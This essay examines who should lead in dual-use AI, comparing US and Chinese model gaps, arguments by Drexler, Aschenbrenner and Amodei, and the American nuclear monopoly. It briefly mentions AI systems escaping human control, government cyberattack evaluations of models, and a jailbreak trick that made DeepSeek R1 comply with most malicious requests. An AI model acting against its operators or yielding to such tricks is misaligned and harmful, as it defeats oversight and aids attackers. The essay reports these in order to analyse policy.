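# Who should lead in developing powerful dual-use technologies, and how a lead is won and kept

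## What does it mean to lead in a dual-use technology?

A dual-use technology serves both peaceful and harmful ends. Nuclear physics is the textbook case. Most power reactors run on uranium that contains about 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily. A bomb needs closer to 90 percent, and the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can reach that level if the operator keeps enriching. In biology, peaceful and harmful uses can be even harder to separate, because harmless work may produce a harmful result. In 2001, Australian scientists trying to develop a contraceptive vaccine to control mouse numbers reported that adding a single gene to the mousepox virus had produced a strain that killed many mice vaccinated against mousepox. The virus does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox.

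An experiment from late 2026 illustrates how artificial intelligence is dual-use. Software companies publish fixes for security flaws some time before the fixes reach users. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe giving such fixes to GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in an offline experiment that harmed no users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to build attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each and without human help. Engineers need the same skill to fix browsers. AI is also useful in the older dual-use fields. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), models now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work in chemistry and biology, which would help both vaccine makers and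 poisoners.

People call a technology transformative when it changes what whole economies or armies can do. Nuclear fission transformed war but changed the electricity supply much less, and it provides roughly a tenth of the world's electricity. The case for calling AI transformative rests on its generality, since one model can write software, plan experiments and find security holes in a browser, and may also speed up the invention of other technologies. The extent of these effects is disputed. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Segal notes that many leaders of AI companies think superintelligence (a hypothetical AI that surpasses people in every field) could arrive within three to five years, but that other researchers are more sceptical.

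In AI, compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips, that developers use to train and run systems, and the frontier is the most capable systems at a given time. Some developers keep a model behind an interface they control. Others release an open-weight model, which means they publish its trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter it. They cannot take it back afterwards. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building their successors, which could turn a small lead into a large one. If that happens and development stays as expensive as it is now, Segal expects that countries outside the leading pair would never catch up.

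### Lead in what?

A lead is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability. This definition is useful only when the capability is specified, because different countries can have the best laboratory result, the largest production capacity, the widest use in the economy and the most usable weapon. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in Berlin in December 1938, so Germany had the laboratory result. Less than seven years later, the United States had the factories and the only bombs. France now gets a larger share of its electricity from reactors than any other country.

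Leadership in AI is similarly split between laboratory results, production and use in the economy. American companies have the best laboratory results, as the test scores below show. It is harder to say who leads in production, because factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips, but the United States gets far more of them than China does. China seems to lead in use, at least in industry. ciw.news' *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*, a summary of Stanford University's annual AI Index, puts China's share of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 at 54 percent. This is a rough measure of AI use, because an industrial robot may contain little AI.

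China also does well at getting other people to build on its models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, points out that most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights and charge much less than foreign competitors. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, the largest such family on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Luong describes a loop in which wide adoption leads to improvements, which lead to further adoption. A country could gain a lot of influence this way without ever having the best model.

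A general claim to "lead in AI" misleads most when the technology is used as a weapon, as one Chinese model illustrates. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. It ranked above the American models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see), and according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) it "all but erased" the American lead. A week after the release, two government testing bodies published results on its ability to carry out cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers also had the models try to exploit 41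 real flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. The strongest American models gained the power to run any code they liked on the target in about 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

So the same model was ahead at building web pages and well behind at breaking into networks. UK AISI and CAISI caution that, for the cyber result, they ran only a small selection of tests, switched off the American models' safeguards to see their full ability, and used a simulated network with no defenders watching it. Whether an ability is usable also depends on who can get access to it, which the averages don't show. A weaker model that anyone can download may do more damage than a stronger one behind a guarded interface. Kimi K3 completed the entire attack in one attempt out of ten, its safeguards did not stop it from trying, and Moonshot planned to publish the weights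 within days.

In *The Race to What?*, an essay critical of the idea of an AI race, Bauschard (2026) lists a dozen things a country could lead in, from cyber defence and robotics to technical education and the ability to work AI into institutions. By Bauschard's test, a lead matters if it changes what one side can do to the other. Being able to attack power stations in ways the other side can neither detect nor repair would count, but ranking one place higher on a leaderboard would not, particularly if the next release reverses it. The test seems right for military questions but a bit narrow otherwise, because a country that cures diseases sooner or sets the technical standards for everyone else has gained something, even if it has no new way to harm others.

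### Who could hold it

The leader in a dual-use technology can be a democratic state, an authoritarian state or a company. Talk of a race between the United States and China leaves out companies, which are important in AI. Governments paid for most of nuclear physics, but much of the money for AI is private. According to Segal, American private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024, while the US government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also understand their systems better than any regulator does.

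A company's lead does not automatically belong to its government. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the use of Anthropic's Claude models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk while, as Segal recounts, US forces were using Claude in operations in Iran. Both are democratically governed actors, a term that here covers governments answerable to contested elections, courts and a free press, and companies or alliances bound by the law of such governments. That status determines who can be held to account by law, but not who decides how the technology is used from day to day.

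An alliance could hold the lead, as the United States, Britain and Canada did when they built the atomic bomb together, though not as equal partners. The likely recruits to an AI alliance are what Segal calls middle powers, including the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea, each hoping for an edge in some part of the supply chain. An international body could also hold the lead. The United States proposed such a body for atomic energy in 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Or nobody might lead, either because the technology has spread so evenly that no one is ahead, or because the countries able to build it have agreed not to.

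### How far ahead the frontier is

In December 2026, American companies are fairly clearly ahead. Chinese developers are some months behind, and the leading companies have stronger models that they have not released. The size of the gap is harder to determine, partly because of how it is measured.

The most widely used measure of AI capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, holds the record at 174, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In Epoch AI's comparison of the United States and China, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

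In the newest measured estimate, dated 23 October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. On a version of the index that uses only cybersecurity tests, GLM-5.3 scores 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and its GPT-5.5 from April (162). GLM-5.3 therefore roughly matches the frontier between March and April, and the lag is the number of months from then to October. By October, the frontier had reached 171.

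The range comes from the gaps between releases. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, describes three ways to handle them. Matching the trailing model to the leading model that scores just below it overstates the lag, and matching it to the one just above understates it. The third method, which scaling01 prefers, fits smooth curves through both sets of scores and measures the lag between the curves. For GLM-5.3, the choice of method changes the estimate by only a month. But the comparison is between open and closed models, and it works as a comparison of China and the United States only because the best open model is Chinese and the best closed ones are American. If a Chinese company has a better closed model, the national gap is smaller. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

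Other measurements land in the same region without agreeing:

| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, general capability, since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 and leading US models, nine tests in five fields, spring 2026 | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general capability, early 2026 | 4 months on average |
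| Mantell and Stewart | Open and closed models, cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The Chinese developer DeepSeek described its V4 model as roughly level with American models of early 2026, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put it nearer to GPT-5, which came out eight months before V4. They disagree mostly about abstract reasoning, cybersecurity and software. In mathematics, CAISI also found V4 close to the best American models. British testers have less of a stake in which country is ahead than either CAISI or DeepSeek. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts recent Chinese open models, including DeepSeek's, four to seven months behind on cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

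Expressing the gap between American and Chinese AI models as a percentage of an index score means very little, because the zero on such an index is arbitrary. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state-owned *China Daily*, put the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 are also about 3 percent apart on the Epoch index, at 163 and 158, in the figures that SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* quotes. A gap in months is easier to interpret, and half a year or slightly more is a fair estimate of the current gap between models that the public can use. That gap may grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned on 27 November that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind, partly because of American export controls.

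Even a perfect measurement of this kind would only show how long ago the leader was where the rival is now. A lead is the time the rival still needs to catch up to the leader's current position, and the two are equal only if the rival advances as fast as the leader did. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that for anyone considering a slowdown, the useful number is the size of the gap if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part (domestic compute, talent and data) and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities cheaply. The larger the American part, the more an American slowdown would also slow China. Nobody has measured the two parts well. Both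 sides may also have unreleased models that public scores leave out, which adds to the uncertainty.

### Two kinds of harm

Whether it matters who leads depends on the danger being considered. One danger is misuse, in which people who control the technology do harm on purpose. Another is loss of control, in which an AI system does harm by acting against the wishes of the people who built or run it. Nuclear weapons can be misused or cause accidents, but they don't pose a danger of loss of control in this sense because they don't form plans of their own.

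Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes both dangers in a sentence that Bauschard quotes and disputes. Amodei warns that AI projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would neglect the risk of AI acting against human wishes, and that even if they escaped that risk, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Amodei's company would be among the leaders if the advice were followed, and the claim that American companies are "carefully preventing" AI from acting against human wishes covers his own firm. Bauschard objects that the military warning assumes AI will obey its operators, while elsewhere in the same essay Amodei fears that AI could escape human control altogether. Bauschard asks why anyone should expect the United States to stay in charge of AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, armies and alliances.

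Who leads directly affects the risk of misuse, because the aims of the people in charge, and the courts, voters and journalists who can stop them, determine what they do with the power. It affects the risk of losing control indirectly, through how carefully the leader builds and how much time it thinks it has. An AI system that its operators could not stop would be equally dangerous wherever it was trained. These risks can also call for opposite choices, since fear of what a rival would do with the technology is a reason to hurry even when the danger of the technology itself is a reason to wait.

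## What is the case for a democracy holding the lead?

K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, made an early version of this case in *Engines of Creation* (1986), which popularized the word "nanotechnology". Much of the book concerns assemblers, hypothetical machines that would build things atom by atom. Drexler called machines that copy themselves replicators, and thought that dangerous ones could destroy all life on Earth. He also expected AI systems that would do engineering far faster than people can. Nobody has built such assemblers, but his forecast for AI has held up better, and his reasoning about who should go first applies to AI with few changes.

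Drexler worried that an oppressive state could use AI and tiny machines to watch people, infiltrate groups and rule territory, whereas nuclear weapons can destroy a country but can't police it. Software that understands speech would let the state listen to everyone without employing a huge number of listeners. Machines could also replace the workers and soldiers rulers have always needed, removing a reason even brutal rulers had to keep their subjects alive. Drexler thought a government that serves its people would then just stop needing them as taxpayers and officials, but one built to exploit them might kill them. He concluded that an oppressive state must not take the lead.

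### Drexler's search for a strategy

Drexler considered the available strategies in Cold War terms and found each insufficient alone. Individual scientists could refuse to do dangerous work, but others would do it. Campaigners could win a ban in a city, a country or an alliance, but only where the public has some say over policy, so even their greatest success would leave the technology to governments that ignore their publics. Drexler saw arguments for one-sided nuclear disarmament, because people can still resist an enemy who has only bombs, but he thought nobody could resist an enemy with replicators and advanced AI.

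He thought a worldwide treaty was more promising, but he expected it to fail for two reasons. First, negotiators can distinguish bomb-making from other work because it requires rare isotopes, but ordinary biochemistry and computing lead to nanotechnology and AI in small, useful steps with no natural place to stop. Second, inspectors of nuclear weapons can look for large objects such as reactors, whereas replicators would be microscopic and software has no physical size. (AI has turned out somewhat easier to inspect than he expected, since training a frontier model takes enormous data centres, though a thief can carry off the finished model on a few disks.) Enforcing a ban by conquest would mean occupying countries that have nuclear weapons, and the conqueror would then have to restrain itself and watch the whole world for ever.

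Drexler thought a secret all-out programme in the West would involve too many people for too many years to stay secret, and Soviet leaders who heard of it might attack while they still could. A balance of power had kept a kind of peace for four decades, partly because a country could fall several years behind in technology without becoming defenceless, but he thought a lag of one day might be fatal with replicators or advanced AI.

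He took joint development with the Soviet Union seriously. The United States and the Soviet Union had flown a joint space mission in the 1970s, and verifying an arms treaty would put each side's experts in the other's laboratories anyway. But he argued that equal strength does not guarantee peace if whoever shoots first can disarm the other. A deal between two superpowers would also do nothing about other countries, hobbyists or accidents.

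Drexler's own proposal combined parts of these strategies. The democracies already led in software and biotechnology, and he wanted them to stay ahead by a comfortable margin, because people who think they are losing a race may panic. They would use their lead to build trustworthy institutions and then automated defences, which he called active shields. They would leave every government in control of its own territory, keep the work as open as its purpose allowed, and invite the Soviets to take part even if they were likely to refuse. Activists would still be useful for delaying particular dangerous steps.

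The proposal is harder to carry out than it sounds. Drexler expected the leader to gain an overwhelming military advantage for a time, and to use it to keep opponents from catching up if the outcome of an arms race was in doubt. That would not have reassured the Soviet military. Drexler saw at least part of this difficulty, and admitted that refusing to give up the lead makes it doubly hard to look harmless.

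### Why he trusted liberal institutions

Drexler saw the danger that a leader would abuse the technology as a new version of an old problem. Democratic governments could already destroy continents and imprison and kill their own citizens. People could live with this because those governments were fairly tame and stable, which he credited to elections, free speech, due process and the rule of law. He also credited the free press, the research community and activist networks, which help keep bureaucracies under control from outside.

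Drexler also made an engineer's argument for checks and balances. Spare parts can make a system reliable even when each part is unreliable. Suppose a bridge needs five cables, each cable has a one in 365 chance of breaking on any day, and a crew replaces a broken cable within a day. With one spare cable the bridge should last for some years, and with five spares, many millions of years. In the same way, a court may catch an abuse that a legislature missed. He noted that redundancy works best when the parts fail independently. If judges, legislators and reporters all depend on one secretive agency for their facts, they can all fail together.

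Drexler wrote that democratic governments are big and sloppy and sometimes commit atrocities, but he did not consider them evil as a whole, because their leaders win power largely by appearing to uphold ordinary ideas of good. He worried more about sloth and incompetence. He also trusted a leading democracy only on the condition that its purposes and methods stay open to public scrutiny. That condition is hard to meet for a programme that has to keep its designs from rivals, and Drexler himself suggested destroying the records of how engineers had made the first assemblers.

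### The argument applied to AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most military version of the argument in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that once AI systems can do research better than people, a country could run the equivalent of a billion scientists and fit a century of military invention into less than a decade, so a lead of a year or two in AI would become a lead of decades in weapons. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with no great advantage in numbers, but with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence might even let a country find and disable an enemy's nuclear forces. The Gulf War is good evidence that a lead of decades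 in weapons can be decisive, but it isn't evidence that a short lead in AI would produce one.

Aschenbrenner's account of dictatorship resembles Drexler's. A ruler with robot soldiers and police would not have to fear a coup or an uprising, so the regime could last indefinitely. Aschenbrenner says he prefers democracy because he does not know what the right values are and wants a system in which people can find and correct mistakes. This is a better reason than national virtue, because it applies even when a democracy has bad leaders, as long as voters and courts can still remove them.

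Aschenbrenner also argues that a lead makes AI safer. Developers two months ahead of a rival would rush, while developers two years ahead could stop for six months at a dangerous point to make sure they could control their system. He considers an early treaty unstable because a country that broke it could pull ahead for good within months. He thinks the democracies should first win clearly, then offer China non-interference in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for limits on the spread of the technology.

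In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published the same year, Anthropic's Dario Amodei finds no strong reason to believe that AI will favour democracy by default, and notes that better propaganda and surveillance would help autocrats. He therefore recommends an "entente strategy", a name also used in a paper from RAND, an American research organisation. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, build quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips. It would then have military superiority as a stick and, as a carrot, would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its strategy, as the United States did with civilian nuclear technology in its Atoms for Peace programme of the 1950s. Eventually even its worst adversaries would do better to accept the offer than to compete. Amodei calls the hoped-for result an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet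 Union collapsed.

Amodei's entente would threaten other governments more than Drexler's plan would. Drexler wanted to leave each government in control at home, and Aschenbrenner would promise China the same. The entente is meant to promote democracy, and Amodei hopes that AI services that censors cannot block will help dissidents. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he supports helping democracies' intelligence services weaken autocracies from the inside. Rulers in Beijing could reasonably see a lead used in this way as a threat to their survival, which gives them more reason to resist it. Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy is against America's own security interests.

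Amodei wrote *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* after DeepSeek released a strong and cheap model in January 2025. He expects that if China can get millions of advanced chips, both it and the United States will have powerful AI, and China may pull ahead overall because it could direct more talent and money to military uses and has a large industrial base. If China cannot get the chips, he expects the United States and its allies to have such AI to themselves for a while, and that lead could last if recursive self-improvement takes hold. Export controls, laws that forbid the sale of sensitive goods to named countries or require a license for it, are the way to keep the chips from China.

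Amodei says the aim is to prevent military dominance, not to keep the benefits of AI from anyone. Soon afterwards, he told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that a company could rent a model to Chinese scientists for work on cancer drugs or energy while blocking requests about hydrogen bombs or hunting for submarines. Anthropic has since tightened its restrictions. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before a US Senate committee, said that it had barred access from China and, in September 2025, barred majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. There may be good security reasons for that, but it means Anthropic is not currently offering China the benefits of AI as an incentive.

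Amodei also told ChinaTalk that he objected to a form of government, not to a people, and that his view would be completely different if China had liberalised. On safety, he said in the same interview that the largest lead he could imagine was about two years, and that the United States might spend six months of it making its own systems safe and still be ahead. He said a law can bind every American company at once, but nothing similar binds both the United States and China. This plan depends heavily on the size of the lead, because six months of caution would leave a year and a half of a two-year lead but almost nothing of the present lead of about half a year.

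Amodei (2026) describes the same trade-off in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September call for a slowdown. He writes that not building AI could leave it to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast is reckless. He wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states as far as that is possible. As Bauschard summarises the essay, the democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead. On this view, a lead gives democracies time for caution, which is close to what Drexler had in mind.

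### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic said after the Paris AI summit of February 2025 that democracies must lead in AI and stop authoritarian countries from using it to dominate the world militarily. The company's fullest statement of the case is *2028* (2026), published in May. Its central claim about misuse is that authoritarian rule has always needed human enforcers to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI may remove that need. In Xinjiang, the Chinese state already combines facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications to repress people on a scale that human officers could not manage alone. Amodei adds that machines would lack the limits people often have on how inhumane they are willing to be.

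History gives this claim some support. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. But in Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters, and the army removed him and carried out the crackdown without him. Human reluctance can protect citizens, but not reliably. AI could remove that protection in a democracy too, as Amodei acknowledges. He warns that tools which need so few operators could let democratic governments bypass the safeguards that stop armies and spies from turning on citizens.

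In Anthropic's first scenario, the United States has tightened its controls on chips and made it harder for Chinese companies to copy its models through distillation. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing, so China doesn't match the models American laboratories release in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world economy runs on American AI, while Chinese companies sell theirs to a small group of autocracies. The American lead attracts allies and skilled researchers, which increases it further. The United States can then bargain with China over AI safety from a position of strength.

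In the second scenario, Washington leaves the loopholes open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up for slightly weaker models by adopting them faster across its economy and armed forces. Its hackers get into critical infrastructure in most countries, and Huawei and Alibaba build cheap data centres throughout poorer countries, which gives Beijing influence there. Anthropic also worries that a close race would put pressure on companies to skip safety tests and make governments hesitate to regulate them.

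These scenarios show what Anthropic wants and fears, but they are a weak test of its argument. A gap of a few months is close to the actual gap in December 2026, so the second scenario partly carries the present forward two years. In both scenarios, American policy towards China decides almost everything. No American government abuses its lead, no American system escapes control, and China never responds to falling behind with anything more drastic than trying to catch up. A reader who compares only these two futures will naturally choose the first.

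### The interests behind the argument

Anthropic would gain from the policies it recommends. Chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, action against distillation protects its products, and government help with exporting American AI would bring it customers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei called for a slowdown, and was preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a possible market of $30 trillion. (It went public in November.) Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, and asks whether the industry should police itself. Aschenbrenner founded an investment firm focused on AI. Even Drexler had an interest in the outcome, since he wanted research on nanotechnology to go ahead.

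The opponents of these policies have interests too. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry rejected Amodei's September essay. In that essay, Amodei had asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia argues that the controls send customers to its Chinese rival Huawei, but it makes its money by selling chips.

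Someone with a stake in an argument can still be right, because a motive doesn't change whether the premises are true or whether the conclusion follows from them. Some of Anthropic's conduct also runs against its short-term interest. It gives up revenue by turning away Chinese-owned customers, and Amodei lists AI companies among the actors who might misuse AI to gain power. Drexler reached much the same conclusion before there were any frontier AI companies to protect, which suggests that commercial interest isn't the only reason to make the argument.

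Anthropic's interest is a reason to check its facts, especially those outsiders can't verify, and to look for options it has left out. Some of the facts hold up fairly well. To show that Chinese developers take fewer precautions, Anthropic cites tests by CAISI, the US government's testing body. When testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The US government is not neutral either, but DeepSeek published the model's weights, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat the test on that model.

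### Five premises

Without the scenarios and the Cold War history, the case comes down to five premises:

1. Someone will build the technology, whatever the democracies do.
2. Being ahead in it confers great power.
3. A democratically governed actor will misuse that power less than its likely rivals would.
4. The democracies can keep the lead for long enough to use it.
5. Trying to keep the lead does not itself cause the catastrophe.

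Each of these claims is at least partly empirical. The claim about misuse also depends on value judgements about what counts as misuse and how to weigh harm to foreigners against benefits to citizens. The conclusion depends on a further judgement about how much risk of catastrophe is worth accepting to reduce the risk of tyranny.

The claim that someone will build the technology is a forecast about people's behaviour, and people who make that forecast can help bring it about. If every laboratory builds AI because it expects the others to, the forecast comes true even if none of them wanted to race. Timing also matters, because if American companies stopped, China would probably still build powerful AI, but perhaps much later.

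Bauschard mainly disputes the claim about power. He accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls the argument that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world "more asserted than demonstrated". The argument leaves out how factories, energy, logistics and alliances affect whether a better model leads to military domination.

The claim about misuse is modest, since a democracy could behave badly and still be a safer leader than the alternative. The American magazine Current Affairs objects that Amodei has a simplistic picture of good democracies that must stop bad autocracies, while he supplies AI to a military controlled by a president the magazine considers reckless. This is a serious objection to trusting a particular government, but it does not show that an authoritarian leader would be safer. A country can also become less democratic between gaining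 a lead and using it. Amodei ranks democracies second only to the Chinese Communist Party among the actors he worries about, and compares them to an immune system that may turn on the body. He would let them use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, but it is hard to decide who should enforce that rule.

The easiest premise to check is that the democracies can keep the lead, because researchers can measure the gap, though imperfectly. Today's gap is well short of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants. It is much harder to establish whether trying to keep the lead would cause a catastrophe, because nobody can compare the same decade with and without a race. The claim that a lead would give great power also makes it harder to defend the claim that pursuing one would avoid catastrophe. The more power a lead would give, the more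 a rival has to fear from falling behind, and the stronger its reasons to cut corners, sabotage the leader or attack.

Someone who finds each premise fairly convincing should therefore be less confident in the whole. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true and they were independent, all five would hold only about a third of the time. They are not independent, so the figure is only an illustration. Even a one-in-three chance would not defeat the case, because a treaty or a halt also depends on doubtful premises, and governments have to choose something. But being wrong about some premises would do more harm than being wrong about others. If a lead gives little power, the democracies will have spent a great deal of money and given up a great deal of caution for a small advantage, but if the race causes the catastrophe, they may not be able to correct the mistake.

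## How much power does a lead give, and how long does it last?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom called the largest kind of lead a decisive strategic advantage. He defined it as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination", whether or not the holder does so. Advocates of an AI race rarely use the phrase, but Mateusz, who wrote a critique of racing for the research group Convergence Analysis, thinks that Amodei's "robust military superiority" and Aschenbrenner's "decisive economic and military advantage" amount to the same thing. This slightly overstates the similarity, because a country can be sure of winning a war without being able to run the world afterwards.

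Mateusz himself relies on that difference. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and still failed to install the governments it wanted. In Afghanistan and Iraq, American forces brought down the government within a few months, so those two wars are better evidence that ruling a country is hard than that beating its army is hard. Mateusz also asks whether a leader could impose its will without causing morally unacceptable harm. A leader willing to kill millions of people needs a much smaller lead than one that is not.

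Bostrom expected a project's lead to depend on the speed of AI's transition from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In the technological races of the Cold War, the second country usually matched the first a few months to a few years later. If the AI transition took decades, several projects would probably complete it at about the same time. If it took days or weeks, the first project might finish before the second had started.

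### Months and doublings

The power a lead gives depends as much on how fast the technology improves as on how long the lead is. Suppose AI capability doubles every d months for both leader and follower, and the leader is L months ahead. The leader has then had L/d more doublings, so it is 2^(L/d) times as capable. If capability doubles every 12 months, a six-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader 64 times as capable. To be ten times as capable, a leader needs a lead of about 40 months in the slow case and a little over three months in the fast one.

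Doubling times in AI have been getting shorter, on at least one measure. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, that length now doubles about every four months, where it used to double every seven. With the same six-month lead, the leader's models could therefore handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as a rival's under the old trend, and about 2.8 times as long under the new one.

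This toy model leaves out most of what turns capability into power. An AI system that can handle tasks 64 times as long isn't 64 times as useful to an army, and nobody knows how to convert task length into military usefulness. The toy model also assumes that both sides improve at the same rate, but a follower may catch up with less effort by copying, or fall behind for lack of chips. Progress might also level off, in which case the follower would eventually catch up, however fast the early doublings were.

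It also leaves out how long the leader needs to use its advantage. If capability doubles every month, a follower six months behind will reach the leader's current level in six months. The leader's technology will be 64 times as capable by then, but its factories, pilots and generals will not have improved by as much. Some weapons also make ratios of capability nearly irrelevant, because a country that can destroy its enemy's ten largest cities can deter an enemy that could destroy a thousand.

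### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from its first test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Its lead in the ability to make a fission bomb was 49 months.

A small group decided in secret how to use the first bombs. Harry Truman became president on 12 April 1945 and got his first full briefing on the bomb project 13 days later. On 1 June a committee under Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. On 11 June seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, argued in the Franck Report that a surprise attack would destroy the trust the United States would need to negotiate controls on the weapon. They proposed demonstrating it to other countries in a desert or on a barren island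 instead. They thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start.

The committee's scientific advisers, including Robert Oppenheimer, replied that they could not propose a demonstration likely to end the war. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. Estimates of the deaths from the bombings by the end of the year range from about 110,000 to 210,000. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August, although historians still argue about how much the bombs and the Soviet Union's entry into the war each contributed to that decision. Japan could not retaliate in kind, so in that month the lead gave the United States about as much freedom to use the weapon as any country has ever had.

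It then had very few bombs, as the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* shows:

| Year | Weapons in the US stockpile | Total explosive yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |

Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives a higher series, from six in 1945 to 235 in 1949, but both series show a tiny arsenal that grew quickly only at the end. Even these numbers overstate what the Air Force could have done at short notice. According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg, all the bombs in the stockpile in mid-1948 were in pieces, a team of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one, and only about 30 bombers could carry them.

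Hardly anyone knew how many atomic bombs the United States had. In a 1949 speech, Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put atomic energy under civilian control, asked whether the country had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs". He said that only the atomic energy commissioners, high-ranking officers and a few others could answer (Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010). The secrecy may have helped the United States, because foreign governments that couldn't count the bombs had to allow for a larger number.

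In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied what an atomic attack on the Soviet Union would achieve. The war plan called for 133 bombs on 70 cities. The officers estimated that it would kill about 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from overrunning Western Europe. The Soviet Union had won the war against Germany despite losing around 27 million people. By this estimate, the American atomic monopoly did not give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, at least not quickly. The United States might have won a long war by producing more bombs while its bombers kept the Soviets from building any, but such a war would have devastated the Soviet Union and probably Western Europe too.

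### Berlin, Eastern Europe and the wars that nobody started

The monopoly also gave the United States less bargaining power than some of its leaders had hoped. James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, expected the bomb to make the Soviets easier to deal with at the London conference of foreign ministers in September 1945. Vyacheslav Molotov, his Soviet counterpart, joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and conceded almost nothing. Over the next three years, while the United States was still the only nuclear power, Soviet-backed communists took full control of Poland, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria, and in February 1948 they seized power in Czechoslovakia.

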